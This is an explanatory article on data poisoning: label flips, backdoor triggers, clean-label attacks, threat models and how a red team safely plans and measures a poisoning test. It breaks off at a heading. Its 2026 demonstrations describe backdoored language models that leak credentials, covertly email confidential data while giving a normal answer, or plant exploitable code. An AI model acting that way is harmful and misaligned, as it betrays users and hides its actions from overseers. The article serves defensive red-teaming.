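# Label-flip and backdoor-trigger attacks on machine-learning models, and how red teams test for them

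## What label flipping and backdoor triggers are

Label flipping and backdoor triggers are two forms of *data poisoning*, in which an attacker changes a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. In a *label flip*, the attacker replaces the correct label of a training example with a wrong one and leaves the input unchanged. For example, the attacker might label a photograph of a truck "deer". In a backdoor attack, the model learns to produce an output chosen by the attacker when the input has a *trigger*, which is a pattern such as a patch, a phrase or a certain length. This learned behaviour is called a *backdoor*, and it does not appear without the trigger.

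An organisation can test how exposed it is to these attacks by using a *red team*, a group authorised to imitate an attacker and find weaknesses before a real one does. The team works on isolated copies of the data and the model, and it plants only harmless behaviour.

### Training, and what counts as a label

Supervised training starts from a *training set*, a collection of examples that each pair an input with a *label*, the answer the model should give. The model is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. For a classifier that sorts photographs into ten classes, the function takes an image and returns ten probabilities, and the class with the highest one is the model's answer. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, write the task of training as a minimisation. Call the inputs xᵢ, their labels zᵢ, the model F and its parameters θ. Training looks for the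 θ that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σᵢ L(F(xᵢ; θ), zᵢ)

L is the *loss*, which measures how far the model's output is from the label. The usual loss for classifiers is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the labelled class. Suppose the model assigns an image of a truck a 90% probability of being "truck" and 2% of being "deer". The loss is about 0.11 if the label is "truck", but about 3.9 if someone has changed the label to "deer".

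The training program lowers the sum in *gradient steps*. For each small batch of examples, it works out which direction to change each parameter to lower the loss on that batch, then moves all the parameters slightly in those directions. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, ran 200 passes over 50,000 images in batches of 256, or about 39,000 steps. The procedure doesn't check whether labels are true, so a flipped label produces a large loss, which the following steps reduce.

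The trained classifier divides all possible images into ten regions. The border between two regions is a *decision boundary*. Training places these boundaries so that, as far as possible, each example falls on the side that matches its label. Wrong labels can therefore shift a boundary.

Developers hold back a *test set* of labelled examples from training so they can measure how well the model does on new images. *Clean accuracy* is the model's accuracy on unmodified test inputs. It is the figure most people look at before they accept a model, but it doesn't measure the trigger's effect if no test image carries the trigger.

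Language models are trained on labels too, although people don't assign most of them by hand. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a classification of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a typical training pipeline. The model first learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in raw internet text, and the label is the token that comes next. Developers then fine-tune the model on demonstrations, where the label is the ideal answer to a prompt. After that, people compare answers and mark the one they prefer. The mark is the label for a second model, which learns to predict such preferences and supplies the reward for further training of the language model.

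Label flipping fits some of these stages better than others. Swapping which of two answers is marked as preferred is a label flip in the strict sense, since the answers themselves don't change. So is pairing an unchanged prompt with a wrong answer. In next-token training, though, each token is the label for the text before it and part of the input for the text after it. An attacker who edits a passage changes inputs and labels together, so the distinction between the two kinds of change mostly disappears.

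### One dataset, two attacks

CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of small photographs, has a training set of 50,000 images, with 5,000 in each of ten classes. If an attacker tampers with 1,500 of these images, the *poisoning rate*, the share of training examples that the attacker changed or added, is 3%.

In version A, the attacker changes the labels of 1,500 truck images to "deer". A model trained on this set misclassifies more ordinary trucks than it should, and its errors are skewed towards deer. It will probably still classify most trucks correctly, because the other 3,500 truck images in the training set kept their correct labels. These errors occur without anyone altering an image.

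In version B, the attacker picks the same 1,500 truck images, changes their labels in the same way, and adds a small patch to the corner of each image. The model trained on this set classifies ordinary images, including trucks, about as well as an untampered model does, but it classifies trucks with the patch as "deer".

So the two label lists are identical and only the patch differs, which means the model can learn the patch as a simple feature that accounts for the wrong labels. Gu and colleagues trained handwritten-digit classifiers with a single bright pixel as the trigger, one for each of the 90 possible pairs of true digit and false answer. On ordinary digits, the error rate rose by at most 0.17 percentage points over the untampered model. On digits with the pixel, the models gave the attacker's answer at least 99.91% of the time. However, classifying digits is an easy task, and the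 attacker in this experiment ran the whole training process and sometimes adjusted its settings to make the attack work.

The attacker in version B has less power than that, as does the attacker in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017). The paper's attacker knows neither the face-recognition model nor its training data and can only add a few examples. About 50 of them, in a training set of around 600,000, were enough for the trigger to work more than 90% of the time. That is a poisoning rate below 0.01%, so the 3% in the toy case is far more than this attack needed.

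"Work" here has an exact meaning. The *attack success rate* is the share of attacked test inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. Dey and Islam compute it over the test images of the class under attack, a set S of 1,000 images:

attack success rate = (1/|S|) Σ 1[f(T(x)) = t], summed over every x in S

Here f is the trained model, T puts the trigger on an image, t is the attacker's class, and the bracket equals 1 when the model predicts t and 0 otherwise. If the model classifies 990 of 1,000 patched trucks as deer, the rate is 99%. The same formula applies to version A, where T leaves the image unchanged.

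Models trained on unpoisoned data still confuse similar things, so an attack success rate above zero does not prove that an attack took place. The attack success rate of such a model is called the *clean floor*. Dey and Islam measured a floor of 0.1% for trucks mistaken for deer and 6.1% for dogs mistaken for cats, so a dog-to-cat attack that scores 6% has done no better than the floor.

Backdoors also differ in how exactly an input must match the trigger. *Near-trigger accuracy* is the share of inputs with a similar but wrong trigger on which the model behaves normally. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a backdoor that responds to one particular pair of reading glasses. The model identifies different people wearing that pair as the same target person, but a different pair has no effect. A backdoor with low near-trigger accuracy also activates on patterns its maker didn't choose, so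 someone is more likely to discover it by accident.

Anyone who receives a finished model without its history has no known trigger to test. They can try to recover a suspected trigger by *trigger inversion*, which uses optimisation to search for the smallest input change that forces a chosen output. Vassilev and colleagues list this as trigger reconstruction.

### Changing only the input, or only the label

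Version B needs control over both halves of a training example. Some attackers have only one.

A *clean-label attack* is poisoning that alters the inputs but leaves every label correct. Vassilev and colleagues give malware detection as the natural setting, because anybody can submit a file to a threat-intelligence service, but the file's label comes from antivirus signatures or some other outside process. Clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples than version B does, but they pass the simplest form of inspection, in which a reviewer compares each image with its label.

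In the opposite case, a *label-only backdoor*, the attacker changes only labels and puts no trigger in any training input. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) showed that this can work for a trigger chosen in advance. Its method, FLIP, first trains models on a conventionally poisoned dataset, like the one in version B, and records how their parameters change during training. It then searches for wrong labels that would change a model's parameters in a similar way when all the images are clean. With 1,500 flipped labels on CIFAR-10 and a faint wave pattern as the trigger, the attack success rate rose from 0.1% to 99.8%, while clean accuracy fell from 92.38% to 89.87%.

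Dey and Islam repeated the experiment and got nearly the same figures, 99.73% and 89.47%, averaged over three runs. With a patch as the trigger, Jha and colleagues report 99.9% success, whereas Dey and Islam got 32.4%. That was a single run, so it is weak evidence against the published figure, but the wave-pattern result is clearly better supported.

The optimised labels closely resemble those of version A, which is awkward for a defender. Of the 1,500 flips in the truck-to-deer attack, Dey and Islam counted 1,297 on trucks and 1,209 that carried the label "deer". But the choice of images matters a great deal. When Jha and colleagues flipped randomly chosen images of the attacked class, they needed roughly ten times as many flips to plant a working backdoor, and clean accuracy dropped quickly. Version A represents ordinary flips of that kind, and the results for FLIP do not apply to it.

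### Where the two attacks sit in NIST's classification

Vassilev and colleagues sort poisoning into four classes, mostly by what the attacker is after.

*Availability poisoning* degrades the model on everything until it is unusable. Label flipping is the simple way to do this and requires no knowledge of the model, but the attacker may have to flip a large percentage of the training labels. If the 1,500 flips in the toy case were spread evenly over the ten classes, each class would have 150 wrong labels among 5,000, which would be a weak availability attack.

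*Targeted poisoning* changes the model's answers on a small number of chosen inputs and leaves its other answers unchanged. An attacker who controls labels can do this easily by inserting a few examples with the wrong label, which the model then learns. Vassilev and colleagues say this is why researchers mostly study the clean-label variant. They also describe attacks on a whole subpopulation of inputs, some of which use flipped labels. Version A is an attack of this kind, since all its flips are on trucks.

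*Backdoor poisoning* is version B. The standard method includes label flipping, because the attacker stamps the trigger on an image and then changes its label to the class they want the model to predict. Clean-label backdoors skip the relabeling. Unlike the first two classes, backdoor poisoning requires access both to the training data and to the model's inputs when it is in use, because somebody has to present the trigger.

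*Model poisoning* alters a model's parameters directly rather than through its training data. A supplier might ship a tampered model, or a participant in federated learning, where many parties train one model by sending in updates, might send a malicious update. Either attack can create a backdoor without changing any labels, so a clean training set is not enough to show that a model from someone else is free of backdoors.

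### A short history

Poisoning is older than deep learning. Vassilev and colleagues trace it to a 2006 attack on software that generated signatures for computer worms. Work on poisoned labels goes back at least to *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (2011), in which Biggio, Nelson and Laskov studied a classifier that separates two classes with a single boundary. They showed that an adversary who controls some of the training data can subvert the classifier's learning, and they proposed a correction to make it more robust. In *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines* (2012), Xiao, Xiao and Eckert gave the attacker a fixed budget and asked which flips would do the most damage. Triggers appeared in 2017, when Gu and colleagues published the patch attack in August and Chen and colleagues followed in December with triggers blended into the training images.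 In 2023, Jha and colleagues combined the two approaches by using flipped labels to plant a trigger.

### Two neighbouring attacks

Poisoning is easy to confuse with two attacks that leave the training data alone. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker modifies after training to make a model get it wrong. Prompt injection hides commands in untrusted text that an application combines with the developer's instructions in a language model's prompt, so that the commands can override those instructions.

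## Choosing the attacker to imitate and the limits of the test

Before planting anything, a red team has to decide which attacker to imitate, because an attacker's position determines what they can change. Someone hired to label photographs can't put a patch on them, and someone who uploads photographs usually has no control over how they are labeled. If a test gives the imagined attacker every power, the attack will nearly always succeed, and the company will learn little about its real exposure.

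The American non-profit MITRE maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems that gives red teams standard names for the techniques they imitate. The broadest relevant entry, *Poison Training Data*, covers changes to the data or its labels, so it includes both versions of the truck-and-deer attack. The poisoned data can arrive through a supplier, or the attacker can break into the system and alter the data there.

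### What each position allows

An *annotator* sees the inputs and supplies the labels, so the natural attack is a label flip. MITRE's *Data*, the ATLAS entry on compromised datasets, lists outside labelling services as a target, since companies often hire them when building private datasets. But a single annotator can only mislabel the items they receive, and if several people label each item and the majority answer wins, one dishonest person changes very little. An administrator at the labelling company can do much more damage because they can edit the finished file. They could also attempt a label-only backdoor like the one Jha and colleagues built, which depends on picking the right images from the whole training set. A test that imitates an annotator should therefore change labels only within one person's share of the work, while a test that imitates an administrator can change any label.

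A *contributor* supplies inputs that somebody else labels. This might be a customer whose messages become training data. Contributors usually mount clean-label attacks, which Vassilev and colleagues consider a realistic threat model. They describe an early example in which researchers filled spam emails with words common in legitimate mail. The spam filter learned from these emails, correctly labelled as spam, and began to block legitimate messages. They also describe intrusion detectors in industrial plants. Operators often retrain these on recent sensor readings, so an attacker who imitates a corrupted sensor's signals during retraining can hide a later attack. ExecutiveGov, a news site on US government contracting, mentions that an army could mislead target-recognition systems without touching a computer, by changing the appearance of vehicles whose images are used for training. To imitate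 a contributor, the team submits material in the format and volume open to an ordinary user, and lets the usual labelling process run.

A *publisher* puts a web page or a complete dataset online and waits for someone to train on it. MITRE's *Publish Poisoned Datasets* covers datasets, including altered copies of ones that people already trust. Whoever writes a page doesn't control whether a crawler finds it or whether the developer's filters keep it. A test should add its documents to the crawler's output in a copy of the pipeline, before the filters run. It shouldn't post them on the open web, because other companies' crawlers would collect them too.

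A *model supplier* can change a model's parameters (its weights) directly. MITRE's *Poison AI Model* includes this, as well as training the model on poisoned data and fine-tuning it further. The supplier needn't be the original developer, because anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its parameters, and upload an altered copy. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes an experiment in which Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a lasting backdoor by changing only about 0.02% of a model's parameters. Further training by the buyer may not remove a backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues cite attacks designed to survive fine-tuning of a model's last few layers. To imitate this attacker, the red team would put a harmless backdoor into a copy of a model the company already uses, then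 submit that copy to whoever approves models from outside.

An *insider* in the training system, or an outsider who has stolen an insider's password, may be able to change the data, the labels, the code and the finished parameters. Gu and colleagues assumed this much access in their digit experiments. Vassilev and colleagues add attacks that alter the model's structure, which become possible when a company outsources training to a cloud service. Almost any attack works with this much access, so it is more useful to give the red team an ordinary engineer's account and find out which edits go through without a second person seeing them. Testing whether the model can learn a backdoor adds little.

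| Position | What the attacker controls | Attack that usually follows | ATLAS techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator | Labels on assigned items | Label flip | Data (AML.T0010.002), Poison Training Data (AML.T0020) |
| Contributor | Inputs | Clean-label attack | Poison Training Data (AML.T0020) |
| Publisher | Web pages or whole datasets | Targeted poisoning or a backdoor | Poison Training Data (AML.T0020), Publish Poisoned Datasets (AML.T0019) |
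| Model supplier | Parameters | Backdoor | Poison AI Model (AML.T0018.000) |
| Insider | Potentially everything in training | Any of these | Poison Training Data (AML.T0020), Poison AI Model (AML.T0018.000) |

MITRE ATLAS lists presenting the trigger as a separate technique, *Insert Backdoor Trigger* (AML.T0043.004), and notes that people may not notice the trigger. So a plan for a backdoor test has to specify both who plants the backdoor and who presents the trigger. For example, an annotator who plants a backdoor in a face-recognition system gains nothing from it unless they or an accomplice can stand in front of the camera.

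However, an innocent user can sometimes set off the backdoor. Kaplan (2026), in *The Mole in the Model*, built a backdoor that responds to confidential drug-research data. A researcher sets it off by using the assistant for their normal work, so the attacker never has to send the model anything.

### Incidents on record

Vassilev and colleagues say poisoning is difficult to carry out in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training, but they list three cases. Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016, learned abusive language from users, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. Spammers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to corrupt its spam filter. Somebody submitted many near-copies of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, which caused misclassifications of that family.

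The attackers in all three cases were contributors who sent material to systems that accepted it from anyone and learned from it. None of them had to bribe an annotator or break into a server, and none planted a trigger. On this record, the risk is best documented for companies that retrain on their users' input, and there is much less evidence of hostile annotators. But three cases are few, and a company that discovers a hostile annotator has little reason to announce it.

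A more recent case is harder to classify. ExecutiveGov cites a study in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on the Pravda network, a pro-Russian group of websites and social media accounts. The study described a coordinated attempt to make AI models repeat Russian disinformation. Later research by the Atlantic Council found that popular chatbots cite the network's sites. But many chatbots search the web while they answer, so they can cite pages that were never in their training data. The citations are therefore weak evidence that the propaganda changed any model's parameters, though they are good evidence that it reaches users.

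*You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), an essay by the code-security toolmaker Semgrep, says there is no public evidence that anyone has deliberately poisoned a widely used open-source model. Kaplan looked for evidence that governments supply their laboratories with ready-made backdoors and also found none in public. This is only mildly reassuring, because a good backdoor stays hidden until someone uses it.

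### Demonstrations from 2026

Security researchers gave a series of demonstrations in 2026. The best known is by Katie Paxton-Fear, a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for Semgrep. According to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, she first tested whether fine-tuning could make a model switch JavaScript coding conventions even when its instructions forbade it. It could, so she then planted a backdoor. After ten poisoned examples, the model reliably wrote code with a flaw that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100. Larger models were easier to compromise.

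The security company ProjectDiscovery tested a backdoor in a setting closer to an office. Help Net Security reports that the company's researchers used a public dataset and a rented graphics processor to hide the backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba. They then ran the model through Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line tool for coding agents. When the trigger appeared, the model disclosed the project's credentials. For a company that uses agents, this demonstration matters more than one in which a model only prints a wrong answer, because an agent can act on the output.

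Kaplan wanted the smallest believable version. He fine-tuned a model with half a billion parameters on his own desktop, using about 200 artificial examples, half of them ordinary conversation. When confidential data appeared, the model called an email tool to send the data to an outside address, then gave a normal answer that didn't mention the email. The tool was a dummy and sent nothing. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes applying the same idea to five open-weight models with different designs. Every change these models made to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, contained the planted code, but they behaved normally on every other task tested.

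In each of these experiments, the attacker fine-tuned the model, as a model supplier could. The experiments are good evidence that making a backdoored model costs little and needs no rare skill. They don't show how likely a company is to install one, because no experimenter had to get the altered model past somebody else's checks. They also provide little evidence about attacks by annotators and contributors, who can't choose the rest of the training data. Kaplan may have a commercial motive for concluding that the remedy is to monitor what agents do, since his employer sells software for that purpose.

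### Is poisoning practical?

Researchers disagree about whether poisoning is practical partly because they have different attackers in mind. Vassilev and colleagues, who call it difficult, consider attackers with control over training. Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, consider attackers who publish data. Large image collections are often lists of web addresses, and some of the domains on them expire. Anyone who buys an expired domain decides what later downloaders receive from it. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have been enough to control 0.01% of the images in one collection of about 400 million. Chen and colleagues planted a working trigger at a slightly lower poisoning rate, although on a different task and with a far smaller dataset.

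Vassilev and colleagues accept the point about cost, and write elsewhere in the same document that an attacker with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets used for training. For language models, the case for imitating the publisher has since grown stronger, because in later experiments about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of several sizes. aiscientist (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, a newsletter post on a paper by Graf and colleagues, describes the imbalance behind this: adding text to the web is cheap, and nobody can inspect a whole training corpus. It is still uncertain how much of the added text survives a particular developer's filters, but a red team can measure that for its own pipeline.

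A separate dispute concerns altered models. Semgrep argues that buyers can't reliably find a backdoor, because even with published parameters nobody can work out everything a model will do, as an analyst can with an ordinary program. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, a reply on a security blog, objects that this mistakes the problem, because a hostile fine-tune is a new file whose *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents, differs from the original's. A company that accepts only the original release with the right hash therefore never loads the altered copy.

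The reply is right about altered copies, and the defence it describes takes little effort. But it doesn't help if the original release contains the backdoor, because the hash will still match. As Kaplan writes, provenance can show who shipped a model but not what it does. So a company that downloads models from unofficial uploaders should test whether its hash checks work, and a company that already has these checks should focus on imitating a malicious developer.

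The team can choose an attacker by listing everyone who can write to each part of the pipeline, removing those whose changes somebody reliably reviews, and starting with the least powerful attacker left who could still cause a serious loss. It should also start with simple methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a check of 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. Researchers found 100 deliberate attempts at evasion among them. The attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images, and hadn't used the optimisation methods common in the research literature. They were attacking a finished model, not its training data, but their choice of methods is a reason to try ordinary label flips before optimised ones.

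### What published guidance asks for

Official advice on poisoning mostly concerns where data and models come from. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners issued an information sheet on AI data security in 2025. According to ExecutiveGov's summary, its steps against poisoning include verifying the origin of data during collection and running quality controls. Vassilev and colleagues add access controls on training data and records that show whether anyone has altered a dataset.

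Help Net Security reports that Microsoft and NVIDIA jointly advise companies to establish a model's origin before testing its behaviour. They recommend using cryptographic signatures to confirm that the file a company received is the one the developer published. If a model has no signature, the company should record its integrity as an open risk. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Microsoft is also expanding its Secure Development Lifecycle, its process for building secure software, to cover data poisoning. In *Trained to betray* (2026), Microsoft researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues treat the risk as current and discuss how poisoned datasets and saved models can let an attacker run code on a victim's machine.

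A red team can test each of these controls. If the company says it verifies hashes, the team changes one byte in a file and sees whether the pipeline rejects it. If the company says it checks label quality, the team plants a known number of wrong labels and counts how many the reviewers find.

### Rules for the test

An unusual risk of a poisoning test is that the poison might work and then spread outside the test. A planted example looks like any other, and several people can pass along a model trained on it before anyone notices. The rules below are mainly meant to prevent this.

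The team first needs written authority from someone entitled to give it for both the data and the pipeline. The document should name the systems, the dates, the people and the attacker the team is imitating. If the test touches a contractor's systems or staff, the contractor must also agree in writing. If a copy of the training data contains personal information, the same privacy obligations apply to the copy as to the original.

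The team then runs the test on an isolated copy. Isolation has to cover more than storage, because many companies retrain automatically from a shared folder and release whichever model scores best. The test account should not have permission to write to production, and the deployment system should not be able to load a test model. If the model can use tools, the team replaces them with dummies, as Kaplan did with his email function.

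The planted behaviour must be harmless even if every other precaution fails. Chaos Labs' *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day* offers a good example to follow. Its trigger makes the model read a demonstration file that contains only a marked test value, so the experimenters can see that the backdoor worked without exposing a real secret. For a classifier, the team can choose two classes that the business treats the same way, so that confusing them does no harm.

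Nobody outside the test should receive the poisoned data or the resulting models. Researchers sometimes publish theirs. Kaplan, for example, put his model and training data online so that readers could try them. A company has less reason to publish, and its backdoored copy of the model is attractive to reuse because it performs the company's real task well.

The team records every planted example in a ledger, with its identifier, original state, new state and a hash. For label flips, the team should compute the hash from the input and the label together, so that a search for it finds only the poisoned pair. Flipping a label doesn't change the hash of the input alone, so a search for that hash would find the legitimate copy in production and give a false alarm. If the pipeline resizes images or rewrites text, the team also needs a hash of the processed version, because even a tiny change produces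 a different hash.

The stop rule should be clear enough that nobody can dispute it during the test. The test stops if a planted example or a test model turns up outside the isolated copy, or if the model does something harmful that the team didn't plan. It also stops if the team finds suspicious examples that aren't in the ledger, because those might be real poisoning. The people who handle security incidents should examine them before the red team disturbs the evidence.

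Reviewers who know about the test will look harder than usual, so the result will overstate how well they normally catch attacks. But someone with the power to stop the test must know about it, and so must anyone who would otherwise report a planted example as a real attack. Usually a handful of people know the details, and the reviewers learn them afterwards. Any planted error that carries a real annotator's name must be excluded from that person's quality score, which may affect their pay.

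At the end, the team deletes the poisoned data and every model that trained on it, along with caches and backups. It then searches production for the hashes in the ledger. The team keeps the ledger under restricted access in case something turns up later.

### A plan for a firm that buys its labels

Suppose an insurer uses a model to sort photographs of parcels into four classes: crushed, torn, wet and undamaged. Each quarter a contractor labels 60,000 new photographs, 15,000 in each class. The contractor has 30 annotators, and only one of them labels each photograph, so each annotator handles about 2,000 photographs, of which about 500 show torn parcels.

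A dishonest annotator who labels every torn parcel "wet" therefore changes 500 labels, a poisoning rate of 0.8% overall and 3.3% within the torn class. In the truck-and-deer case, the attacker flipped the labels on 30% of the trucks. Matching that share here would take 4,500 labels, which is all the torn parcels of nine annotators. An administrator at the contractor could change that many without help by editing the finished file. The red team needs a separate run for each attacker, because the firm might be safe from one and exposed to the other.

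| Item | Plan |
|---|---|
| Question | Would the firm notice wrong labels from its contractor before it used a model trained on them? |
| Attackers | One annotator; one administrator at the contractor |
| Powers | Both can change labels. Neither can alter photographs or see the model or the training code. |
| ATLAS techniques | Data (AML.T0010.002), Poison Training Data (AML.T0020) |
| Planted data | Annotator run: 500 torn parcels labelled "wet", all from one person's share. Administrator run: 4,500, drawn from the whole file. A third run with no changes gives the clean floor. |
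| Why it is harmless | The insurer pays torn and wet claims at the same rate. |
| Location | A copy of last quarter's delivery in separate storage, with no write access to production and no route to deployment |
| Authority | Signatures from the head of claims, the owner of the data pipeline and the contractor's director |
| Who knows | The signatories, two red-team members and one engineer who can halt the test. Reviewers receive the copy as a normal delivery. |
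| Ledger | Photograph number, old label, new label, run, and a hash of the photograph and new label together |
| Stop rule | Halt if a ledger entry or test model appears outside the copy, or if reviewers find apparently deliberate errors that aren't in the ledger. End after four weeks in any case. |
| Disposal | Delete the altered files, models, caches and backups, search production for the ledger's hashes, and correct any annotator scores. |

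The plan depends on the contractor having no control over the photographs. If its staff also take the pictures, they can put an object in the frame and choose the photograph's label, so the firm needs a backdoor test as well.

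## Setting the measures: how the two kinds of damage differ

The insurer's plan lists the labels that the red team will change. Before changing any, the team has to decide what to measure in the trained model, because some kinds of poisoning lower clean accuracy while others barely change it.

### What each attack damages

The most useful addition is *recall*, the share of a class's test inputs that the model classifies correctly. If a model recognises 940 of 1,000 test trucks, its truck recall is 94%. The table compares a trigger backdoor with indiscriminate label flips, which spread wrong labels over every class, and with label flips from one class to another, such as truck to deer.

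| | Indiscriminate flips | Flips from one class to another | Trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Falls as the flips increase | Falls by no more than the class's share of the test set, if other classes hold steady | Barely changes |
| Recall in each class | Falls in all classes | Falls in the attacked class | Barely changes |
| Inputs with the trigger | No special effect | No special effect | Model gives the attacker's answer |
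| Must someone alter the input at use? | No | No | Yes, unless the trigger occurs naturally |
| Ordinary test that would notice | Overall accuracy | Recall by class | None |

*Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025) also concludes that overall accuracy catches neither targeted flips nor backdoors, and that per-class results catch only the flips.

These are typical cases, and some attacks share features of both columns. The label-only backdoor that Jha and colleagues built lowers clean accuracy by a few points, so a careful accuracy check might detect it. If an attacker poisons a large part of a small class, the model may fail on that class with or without the trigger, as happened in Dahme's traffic-sound experiment.

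The table also assumes that the test set has correct labels. Companies often make a test set by holding back part of the same delivery they train on. If a hostile annotator labelled that part too, the test set contains the same kind of wrong labels, and the model is marked correct when it repeats them. The insurer should have its own staff label the test photographs.

### How much damage overall accuracy can hide

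Overall accuracy is an average of the class recalls, weighted by class size. If class c makes up a share β_c of the test set and has recall r_c, then

accuracy = Σ_c β_c r_c

Suppose an attack lowers recall in one class, whose share is β, from r to r′ and leaves the other classes alone. Only one term of the sum changes, so

fall in accuracy = β(r − r′) ≤ β

The inequality holds because recall can't fall by more than 1. An attack that makes the model misclassify every member of a class therefore lowers accuracy by at most 3 points if that class makes up 3% of the test set. If the attack removes 96 points of the class's recall, accuracy falls by 0.03 × 0.96 = 0.0288, or about 2.9 points. A model that drops from 90% to 87.1% looks only slightly worse, but it now fails on nearly every member of the class.

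This bound limits the size of the fall in overall accuracy, but whether anyone notices the fall depends on how noisy the accuracy figure is. With 1,000 test inputs, an accuracy near 88% is uncertain by about 2 points either way, so a 2.9-point fall is easy to dismiss. With 10,000 inputs the uncertainty is about 0.6 points, and the same fall should stand out, unless accuracy also varies a lot from one training run to the next. Dahme, who gives the bound and the 2.9-point example, therefore goes too far in concluding that such attacks are provably invisible to anyone who monitors only overall accuracy.

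Dahme also defines β as the class's share of the training examples. The weights in the average come from the test set, so β should be the class's share of the test examples. The two shares are about equal when a company splits its data at random, but they can differ widely when it builds the test set separately.

Recall on the other classes may change too. Flipping truck labels to "car" can make a model more likely to predict "car", which might raise car recall a little. Where cars make up 84% of the inputs, as in Dahme's recordings, one extra point of car recall adds 0.84 points to overall accuracy and offsets more than a quarter of the 2.9-point loss.

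A test set with equal numbers from each class makes the damage easier to see. With six classes, the same 96-point loss of recall would lower overall accuracy by 16 points. But with 100 classes it would lower it by less than one point, so balancing the test set doesn't replace reporting recall for each class. It also helps to publish the *confusion matrix*, a table that counts how often the model gives each answer for each true class. Flips from torn to wet should raise the count in one cell, whereas a model that is merely worse than last quarter's will usually show errors in many cells.

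A backdoor is the extreme case of the bound. It ruins inputs that contain the trigger, and an ordinary test set has none, so errors on those inputs can't lower measured accuracy at all. The bound also applies within a class. If an attack affects only fire engines, and fire engines are 3% of the trucks, truck recall can fall by at most 3 percentage points. A team worried about a particular subgroup therefore has to measure it separately.

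### Formulas for the three main measures

The attack success rate, as before, is the average of 1[f(T(x)) = t] over S, the test inputs under attack. The other two measures have the same form. Let D be the whole test set, with inputs x and correct labels y, and let T′ add a similar but wrong trigger. Then:

clean accuracy = (1/|D|) Σ 1[f(x) = y], summed over D

near-trigger accuracy = (1/|S|) Σ 1[f(T′(x)) ≠ t], summed over S

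S must leave out inputs whose correct answer is already t. If t is "deer", a deer photograph that the model labels "deer" isn't a successful attack, and counting it would inflate the rate.

The near-trigger formula counts any answer other than t as normal. Requiring the correct answer would be stricter, but a wrong patch can cover part of an image and cause ordinary mistakes unrelated to the backdoor. The choice of T′ matters more. A patch in a different corner tests something different from a patch of a different colour, so the team should try several near-triggers and report the result for each.

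Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, apply the same three measures to a language model with a backdoor that makes it switch from English to German. They define "clean accuracy" as the share of outputs that don't switch language when the trigger is absent. A perfect attack scores 100% on all three measures. But a model could write nonsense in English and still score 100% on this clean accuracy, so a team using it also needs to test whether the model can still perform its normal tasks. Souly and colleagues ran standard language benchmarks for this purpose in their fine-tuning experiments.

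A defence can push attack success to zero by ruining the model, so leaving out clean accuracy can make a bad result look good. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences. Attack success was reported for about 65% of the defences presented at AI conferences, but clean accuracy for only 48%. At security conferences the figures were 80% and 39%. When the team tested defences on ImageNet-1K, a large image collection with 1,000 classes, several left clean accuracy near zero.

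### The clean floor

On CIFAR-10, Dey and Islam measured clean floors of 0.1% for truck to deer and 6.1% for dog to cat. An attack success rate of 7% would therefore be strong evidence of poisoning for the first pair but almost none for the second. The floor also sets the target for a repair, since nobody should expect a repaired model to mistake dogs for cats less often than a clean one does.

Image triggers alone usually do little to make a clean model give the attacker's answer. In experiments by Jha and colleagues, clean models gave that answer on 0.0% to 0.3% of triggered images across eight combinations of dataset, network and trigger.

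Some text triggers can elicit the attacker's answer even from a model with no backdoor. In *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) tested text classifiers trained only on clean data. When the trigger was a writing style, a program rewrote each test sentence in that style, such as poetry or the style of the Bible, and the clean models gave the attacker's answer on 79% to 91% of the sentences. When the trigger was an unusual sentence structure, the rate on SST-2, a set of film reviews, was 25% for one network and 48% for another. With the simplest kind of trigger, inserted into otherwise unchanged text, it was about 9%.

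Shen and colleagues found two reasons for the high rates, neither of which involves a backdoor. Rewriting produced sentences unlike anything in the training data, which the models misclassified. It also changed the meaning of some sentences, so that the attacker's answer became the correct one.

They therefore propose reporting the *attack success rate difference*, the poisoned model's rate minus the clean model's. On a hate-speech dataset, the poetry trigger scored 90.0% on a poisoned model and 88.6% on a clean one, so poisoning added about 1.5 points. The inserted trigger on film reviews scored 100% on a poisoned model and 8.9% on a clean one, a difference of 91 points.

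The formula takes the absolute value of the difference, which is a mistake for a red team. If a poisoned model scores 3% against a floor of 6%, the attack has achieved nothing, but the formula gives a positive 3 points. Keeping the sign avoids this. Reporting both rates next to the difference also helps, because a floor of 89% limits the difference to 11 points, however well the backdoor works.

### Control runs

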